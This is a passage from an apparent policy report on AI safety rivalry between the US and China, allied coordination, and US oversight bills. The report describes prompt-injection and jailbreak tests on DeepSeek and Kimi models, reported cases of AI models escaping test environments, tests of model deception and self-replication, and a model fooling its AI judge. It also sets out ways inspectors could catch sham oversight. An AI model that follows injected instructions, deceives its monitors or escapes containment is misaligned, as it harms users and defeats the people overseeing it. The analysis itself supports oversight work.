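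In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about how their models work. The commitments don't include a promise to stop at a particular level of risk. They also set no minimum for staff, time or compute, so a company could meet them while spending very little.

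In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the closest Chinese counterpart to a Western company's framework. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines" mark risks that a developer should never accept. But neither organisation sells a leading commercial model, and the companies that do don't have to follow the framework.

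DeepSeek has published some safety results. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's filters running. The paper came out eight months after R1's release. American developers usually publish safety results when they launch a model, though Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 several weeks before its safety report.

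### What testers found

Most public comparisons come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its job includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it has an interest in the results, but it publishes its methods in some detail.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read, such as emails and web pages. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

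CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers, so its results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's service and are most relevant to customers who download the models. A newer DeepSeek model did no better in an independent test in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past its safeguards almost every time.

Zhipu's results are more mixed. CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks, but CAISI found that it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Chinese developers evidently differ in how well they protect their models, and weak safeguards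 aren't an inevitable result of working in China.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why a test of dangerous abilities shouldn't be mistaken for a test of safety. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking skills. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The low score means that K3 was worse at hacking, but Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

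CAISI explains that the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the assessment can't show whose safeguards are better.

Chinese researchers have tested for loss of control too, although China's filing rules don't require it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 technical report examined Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

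All these tests examine finished models, so they don't measure how much computing power or staff time a developer used for supervision during training, which a training mandate would regulate. A model might do badly because its developer spent little on safety, or because it spent the money on the wrong methods.

### American practice as it is

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers companies as well as models. In December 2025, its expert reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, as did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Alibaba got a D−. By this measure, the large gap is between three American developers and the rest. The reviewers gave credit for published company policies, which may disadvantage Chinese companies because the state imposes many of their duties.

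American developers have also failed to contain their models. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke out of test environments in 2026, as K3 did.

Matching present American practice would cost a Chinese developer fairly little, since data screening and the newest conversation filters each add about 1 per cent to compute costs. The hypothetical 30 per cent requirement would cost much more, but no American developer has shown that it spends that much on oversight, so a Chinese developer that refused to do so would not yet be doing less than its American rivals.

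### What developers would gain or lose

The same 30 per cent requirement would probably delay a Chinese developer more than an American one. A Chinese developer with a fixed supply of chips would lose 1.8 months, compared with 1.0 month for an American developer whose compute keeps growing. A requirement of about 16 per cent would delay the Chinese developer by one month.

Beijing could reasonably ask for a lower percentage on these grounds. Washington would find that hard to accept in public, because American developers would appear to bear nearly twice the burden. Negotiators could instead set the duty in months of delay, but they would have to agree on how fast each country's algorithms are improving.

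Open-weight release also reduces what a developer gains from some safeguards. A customer who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the developer's filters, and CAISI warns that users can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model this way. Oversight during training has a more lasting effect, because a model that has learned to report its mistakes honestly will keep doing so after someone downloads it, at least until someone retrains it. But customers can't easily see this benefit, so few will pay extra for it.

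Foreign customers could give Chinese developers a reason to match Western safety costs. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A bank that shared this worry might avoid Chinese models. If outside inspectors could confirm that a developer had supervised its training properly, the developer might win back such customers, and the revenue would then offset part of the cost of oversight.

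### Xi's call for human control

China's leader, Xi Jinping, made his clearest recent statement on the subject at the White House on 24 September 2026, when he said that China and the United States should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

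Chinese industrial policy aims to spread AI quickly. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. The targets are compatible with Xi's statement, since a government can want AI to be both widespread and under human control. But delays for oversight would make the targets harder to reach.

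Open-weight releases are harder to reconcile with human control, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee calls them "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. They also have a commercial explanation, since a company short of chips can reach many more users if those users run the model on their own hardware. Beijing has so far allowed these releases even for models close to the frontier.

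### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May they agreed to set up a trade council. The AI talks apparently achieved less. Before the September summit, The Next Web reported in a headline that the last ones had "produced nothing".

The next round took place in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the two delegations. Both were also negotiating tariffs at the same meetings, so a trade dispute could easily hold up progress on AI.

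After the Washington summit in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments confirmed the channel. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what each side would have to tell the other.

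China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks closest to training oversight, since two countries can't compare their duties until they agree on how to test the results. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

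Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The pledge covers how armies use AI, so a developer could comply with it without supervising training.

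It isn't clear whether the dialogue met in November, as the White House had said it would. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come and that nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation between the leaders but no separate session of the dialogue. The governments may have counted the summit as the promised exchange, or they may have missed their deadline.

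The talks reveal little about whether China would match a costly mandate, because the United States has neither adopted nor offered one. A Chinese refusal would be informative only if the United States first made a serious proposal.

### Readings of Beijing's intentions

China's leaders may have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The Communist Party closely controls what chatbots tell the public and is unlikely to welcome a system that ignores its instructions. Official Chinese guidance has discussed loss of control since 2024. Beijing might therefore accept some safety costs if it believed the danger was real and the United States was bearing similar costs. The main evidence against this view is that China's binding rules still don't require tests for deception or escape, even though the party could add them without anyone else's approval.

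Wong and Fedasiuk see China's international plans for AI as a bid for influence. China has proposed a series of them since 2023, and in May 2026 its vice-minister of science and technology promoted China's role in UN-led frameworks. If other countries adopt rules like China's, Chinese companies can export their models more easily while American ones face extra costs. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be more performance than substance but think Beijing gains diplomatically anyway. Washington's hostility to global governance makes this easier, since China can call for limits that it expects the United States to reject.

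A third possibility is that China favours restraint only while it is behind. Any agreement that slowed the leader would help China catch up, and Beijing might lose interest once it caught up. But in the game theory of mutual deals, a country in second place also has a strong reason to cheat, because it expects to lose a fair race. If this reading is right, China would support a ceiling on the most capable models, which would mainly restrict American developers, and resist a duty that burdened both countries equally.

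These motives can coexist. The foreign ministry may want influence while the internet regulator worries about control and Moonshot wants more customers. American policy also reflects mixed motives, since Bessent has promoted the dialogue while defending limits on China's chips.

### How each side could check the other

Chips are much easier to check than training methods, because a large data centre can show up in satellite images or electricity records. But outside estimates like Epoch AI's for Huawei's Horinger site are far too uncertain to show whether a 30 per cent oversight requirement is being met, and even an exact chip count would not show what the chips were computing.

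Inspectors could check the computation itself by repeating random parts of a training run, as under a conditional chip licence. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which chips save occasional snapshots of the model for inspectors to compare.

Suppose inspectors divide a training run into 1,000 stretches and repeat 50 of them at random, which takes about 5 per cent of the run's compute. If the developer secretly skipped oversight in 50 stretches, the inspectors have a 93 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. If it skipped oversight in only 10, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Random checks therefore work well against a developer that skips much of the required oversight, but less well against small violations.

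Sham oversight would be much harder to detect. A developer could spend the full 30 per cent on an AI judge that approves almost everything. Inspectors who repeated the computation would get the same approvals and find nothing wrong. In DeepMind's debate experiment, the model learned to fool an honest judge while its scores kept rising, so scores alone can't show whether supervision is working.

To catch this, inspectors could secretly give the judge some answers they know are wrong. If they used 200 and a competent judge should catch 160, a judge that caught only 20 would be easy to spot. Inspectors would have to keep the test answers secret and write new ones each time, or a developer could train the judge to recognise them. They would also have to agree with the developer on which answers were wrong, which is difficult for the research tasks that most need oversight.

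None of this would reveal a second training run at an undeclared site. To check compliance with a training duty, inspectors would also need to count and locate the country's chips, then compare the computing power used in the declared runs with the total available.

Access would also be unequal, because Americans can download and test most leading Chinese models, whereas Chinese inspectors would need permission to examine Claude or GPT. American developers are unlikely to grant it while they accuse Chinese companies of copying their models. A neutral laboratory, perhaps in Singapore, could test both countries' models without giving either side the other's weights.

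As an easier first step, the two governments could each test the same open-weight model for deception and dangerous abilities, then compare results. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and large differences would show how far they were from a common standard.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Each reading predicts something different about what Beijing will do when restraint is expensive or earns it no credit abroad.

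| Observation | Fear of losing control | Bid for influence | Restraint only while behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| China requires deception tests for unreleased models, with no American equivalent | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| China reports a serious incident before foreigners discover it | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| China accepts inspectors in its laboratories | Likely if the access is mutual | Unlikely | Possible if the deal slows American developers more |
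| China keeps costly limits after its models take the lead | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The incident channel may provide the earliest evidence. Foreign testers found K3's escape, so Beijing had no chance to report it first. If a Chinese model escaped from its developer's laboratory and Beijing told Washington within days, that would be good evidence of a real interest in control, because China would be admitting a failure it could have hidden. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, since there might have been no incident serious enough to report.

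Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they defined "minimum guardrails" to cover training before release, with a date and a way to check compliance, that would be the first sign that either government would accept safety costs. Washington could learn more by offering a small mutual duty, such as 5 per cent of training compute with random inspections. If Beijing rejected even that while still calling for human control, it would be much harder to believe that fear of losing control was its main motive.

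## Common requirements among allied countries

The United States could agree on oversight rules with the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea without China's consent. Common rules would make it harder for developers to avoid a mandate by relocating among these jurisdictions, and would make compliance cheaper. They would do much less to prevent Chinese developers from displacing regulated ones, because Chinese developers could still train models without following the rules. Arrangements in place in 2026 mostly cover testing and disclosure, and none requires developers to spend a set amount on oversight during training.

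### Four ways to coordinate

A hypothetical company trains a model in the United States for $1 billion and expects to earn $1.4 billion from it in the United States, $440 million in the EU and $160 million in Japan. All three require 30 per cent more training compute for oversight, but each requires a different method and gives no credit for the others. The company would have to spend $300 million for each market, so it would pay for the United States and the EU and withdraw from Japan.

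Under *identical duties*, all three legislatures pass the same rule, so the developer spends $300 million once and has no reason to leave Japan. But three regulators still check the model separately, and they may interpret the rule differently. Such differences are why Meta planned to release models in Britain that it withheld from the EU.

*Mutual recognition of audits* means that each regulator accepts the others' inspections. If three countries each take a month to review a developer in turn, recognition cuts the wait from three months to one. However, the developer could choose the most lenient auditor, whose approval would then open all three markets. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem by assessing each other's inspectorates. The EU and the United States did this first, and have relied on each other's checks of medicine factories since 2019. AI regulators could do the same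 and repeat a few audits at random. They would also have to limit recognition to the audits and keep applying their own rules, or the developer could comply with only the weakest rule.

*Shared technical standards* establish how to measure oversight but let each country decide how much to require. A standard could, for instance, define training compute or specify how many planted errors an AI judge must catch. If the United States required 10 per cent, Japan 20 and the EU 30, a developer that met the EU requirement would satisfy all three. Going from 20 to 30 per cent would cost the developer $100 million and protect $440 million of European earnings, so it would probably train to the European level.

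Under *conditional market access*, all three regulate the sale of models wherever they were trained, so moving the training run to a fourth country would save nothing. The other three instruments don't prevent such a move by themselves, because countries could adopt identical laws that apply only within their own borders. Conditional access also works if the largest country drops out, because the EU and Japan together bring in $600 million, twice what the oversight costs. Japan alone brings in too little to make the developer comply.

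### The institute network and its joint tests

The main body that could support mutual recognition began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The new name reflects a narrower remit of improving how institutes test AI. The network can't license a model, fine a developer or order anyone to supervise training.

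Its members have run three joint testing exercises. For the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 as a pilot for comparing methods. In the second, led by Singapore, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards varied in strength between languages, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Its organisers said they were mainly studying the testing methods, not the models.

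These results show why mutual recognition would be difficult today. If Japanese and French auditors can get different answers from the same model because of the language or the grader, neither can safely rely on the other's certificate.

The network published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators use the same scoring rules and graders when they compare models. It allows more variation in prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. This variation is sensible for research, but it gives an auditor some freedom to make a model look better or worse.

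The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which is where deception would show up. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article from Britain's AI Security Institute, the members will work on agents next. The article also describes a Canadian proposal that evaluators publish their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as material on biological weapons. A regulator that relied on a foreign audit would probably need confidential access to those details.

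### Company reports, the EU code and the Paris declaration

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they find risks, secure their models and manage training data, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The G7 praised a revised version in 2026 as a way to make countries' approaches to risk more coherent. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but a company can take part even if it does very little in these areas.

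The EU's code of practice has more legal weight because it is linked to the AI Act. Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral also signed it in 2025, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list of signatories that the Commission published that August included no Chinese companies. The code covers training, since signatories must assess risks at chosen points during development as well as before release. It also requires evaluations that other testers can reproduce, which mutual recognition would need. But it lets developers decide the amount of supervision.

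On 9 November 2026, governments and companies adopted a declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also committed to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording could allow one country to accept another's standards.

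The Paris Call declaration has no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Britain wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing".

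| Arrangement | Legal force | What it covers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Guidance for testers | Nothing so far |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | Descriptions of company practice |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Risk assessments at points chosen by the developer |
| Paris declaration | Voluntary | A way to shut a model down |
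| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Not yet settled |

A duty to use 30 per cent more compute for oversight would be a new kind of commitment for all the allied countries. It would be easiest to start with a shared definition of oversight compute, since they could agree on that before agreeing on a percentage.

### What the Basel accord achieved

Bank regulators faced a similar competition problem in the 1980s. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks that hold less of it can lend more cheaply, and American banks complained that Japanese rivals were taking their business this way. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint capital standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so other governments had good reason to negotiate. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, published an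 accord that required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk.

In a 1999 study for the committee, Patricia Jackson and colleagues found that the average capital ratio at large banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. They could not tell how much of the increase was due to the accord and how much to pressure from investors. Hal Scott and Shinsaku Iwahara argued in 1994 that the accord had not equalised competition between banks from different countries, because those countries still differed in taxes, accounting and how readily they rescued banks.

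Banks also found loopholes in the accord. It gave nearly all loans to private companies the same weight, so a bank could sell its safest loans and keep the riskier ones without having to hold more capital. A promise to lend required no capital if it lasted less than a year, so banks offered credit lines of 364 days. If an oversight mandate counted every unit of compute spent on oversight equally, developers would likewise choose whatever qualifying oversight interfered least with their work, such as an AI judge that approves almost everything.

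Two countries with indispensable markets brought the rest into the Basel agreement on bank capital within about 18 months, which is an encouraging precedent for starting other agreements. The precedent is less encouraging for AI training, because regulators could read a bank's capital from its accounts, but there is no accepted measure of how well a developer supervises a model.

### American opposition

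In AI, the United States has the most important market and is resisting common requirements. It accepted common principles at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, where leaders unanimously backed "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessment methods, according to the G7 Research Group. France then tried to set up a high-level working group to evaluate frontier models and share information about incidents, but the United States refused. The Greek newspaper To Pontiki, citing Politico, reports that a White House official called the plan needless bureaucracy and that the United States asked the other six countries to wait for its own assessment. France has proposed resuming the talks in December.

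The administration also objects to institutions that might write rules later. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials planned to urge G20 members to create no new bodies for governing AI. The United States remains a member of the institute network, where CAISI says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Technical standards are therefore the most likely form of cooperation with this administration, because it can present them as measurement.

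The midterm elections of November 2026 may change this, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, see AI safety as one of the most likely areas of agreement with Europe. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and closer ties. But the US and Europe have not yet agreed on a text, and Trump still controls trade policy and can veto bills. After the Commission fined Google in July, he threatened a trade investigation and tariffs, and he could respond the same way to a European rule that kept American models out.

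American states can align their laws without a treaty. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. States can copy disclosure rules more easily than costly training duties, because the first state to impose a costly duty bears the competitive risk.

### Holdouts and weak standards

A single country outside the group could offer cheap electricity and no oversight duty. If the group made market access conditional on meeting its common requirements, that offer would be worthless for a model meant for sale inside the group. But a developer could still train a model there for its own research and use it to build later products. To prevent this, the market access rule would have to cover the models that contributed to a product as well as the product itself, and inspectors would struggle to trace those contributions.

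Including the holdout can be just as damaging. If the United States would accept a 5 per cent requirement, Japan 20 and the EU 30, an agreement that needs everyone's consent will settle at 5. Basel reduced this problem by setting a minimum and letting countries require more. But a country that chose 30 per cent would again be acting alone on the 25 points above the minimum. Governments may also have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before one international session, governments were the only group to rank strengthening countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

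Waiting for agreement can also delay national laws. Britain intends to seek international safeguards before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If every ally did the same, each would be waiting for the others before legislating.

China's absence matters most for displacement. A mandate shared by every American ally would still delay American developers by two to three months, by the earlier estimates, and Chinese developers would gain as much ground as if the United States had acted alone. Only making market access conditional on compliance would shift some of the burden to them. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says the EU and the United States make up 70 per cent of the world market, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. That would give Chinese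 companies that want paying customers there a strong reason to comply, but not those that give their models away or sell mainly at home.

### The smallest group that would matter

Most frontier computing power is in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the paper's dataset and China about 15 per cent, while Britain, Germany and Japan had marginal shares. A common rule on AI training that did not include the United States would therefore miss most frontier training, however many other countries joined.

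Allies could still use access to their markets as leverage if Washington stayed out. Suppose Britain, Japan and South Korea each provide 6 per cent of the $2 billion that the developer expects to earn. If only one of them required oversight costing $300 million, the developer would leave, since that market is worth just $120 million. It would stay if all three shared the same requirement, because together they are worth $360 million. Adding the EU would give them a comfortable margin, provided they could withstand American tariffs.

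To stop developers from training somewhere else, the group needs the countries that supply the chips, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If all five made supply conditional on oversight, a country that stayed out could attract frontier developers only with the chips it already had or could buy from China. This would close most of the gap that lets developers avoid oversight by relocating, and the EU's market would strengthen the five governments' position.

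Closing the displacement gap would require adding China as a sixth member. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, similarly argues that Britain's plan needs both the United States and China. Britain got both countries to sign the declaration at its 2023 safety summit, as Ritchie and colleagues note, but that declaration imposed no burdensome duties. A group built around chips would also need a new forum, because Taiwan does not belong to the institute network, the G7 or the G20, and did not sign the Paris declaration.

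## What governments have imposed under competitive pressure

Between 2024 and 2026, American and European officials dropped, delayed or weakened several AI oversight duties, often citing competitiveness. But American states also passed binding rules for frontier developers, and federal oversight tightened in the second half of 2026, just after Kimi K3 had come close to the frontier. This record only partly fits the claim that foreign rivalry prevents costly oversight, which implies that governments should have regulated least when Chinese models were closest to American ones.

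### A repeal and a veto

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order made developers tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months before DeepSeek's R1 came out, arguing that the order hindered innovation. R1 therefore can't have caused the repeal, although David Sacks later cited the model in defending it.

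California's SB 1047 would have gone much further. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a large model and to be able to shut the model down. The Carnegie Endowment notes that critics also objected to the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and argued that rules affecting American competitiveness should be federal.

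Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use, so it could miss dangerous small models and give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but his veto message didn't mention China.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries.

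Members of Congress have since proposed overriding less and less state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, would have stopped states only from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. By December, Hashim and colleagues report, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws.

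### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, giving the state evidence for later rules.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. Before signing, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier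 developers, starting in 2028.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States may now go further. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium could cost developers far more than SB 53 does.

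### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page safety accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
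2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer makes it one of the few American measures that directly cover supervision during training. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

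The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on time and still have no findings a year later.

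### Whether Washington already approves releases

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that since then the reviews have been voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but its best evidence comes from OpenAI. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

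In practice, this was a requirement for approval, at least for GPT-5.6. One clearance and one forced withdrawal don't prove that every later model has needed permission, but Hashim and colleagues still described licensing as the administration's current approach in December. Their description is hard to check because the government finalised its framework in August without publishing it.

These interventions are some evidence against the claim that rivalry prevents oversight. The administration opposes "robust regulation" because of China, yet it delayed one leading developer's launch by 12 days and took another's models off the market for 18. Those periods are 40 and 60 per cent of the one-month review in the hypothetical mandate. But the interventions affected access to finished models, and both companies could keep training.

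### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

Three federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

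Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A developer could perhaps count staying ahead of China as a benefit. The July text also let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although many frontier models already fall below it. Sponsors revised the bill in November, and the new version still has no binding federal safety standards.

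Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would largely formalise what the administration already does. The Act would also give developers a published procedure, which they lack now.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

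SAFE would also allow CAISI to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, and to require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth could delay developers much more than the hypothetical 30 per cent compute requirement. Anthropic's unreleased models gained about 3.5 points a month on the company's capability index between August and November 2026. Suppose CAISI set a limit of 2 points a month. After a year, a developer would have gained 24 points instead of 42, putting it about five months behind its previous pace. If Chinese developers gained 3.5 points a month, they would close a four-month American lead in a little over nine months. The delay from the compute requirement would stay at two or three months unless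 the requirement also slowed research.

CAISI might never use this power, or might set a limit too high to affect anyone, since its job includes advancing American leadership. Most of SAFE's duties would not start until 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If Trump signed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028.

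### Delays in Europe and Britain

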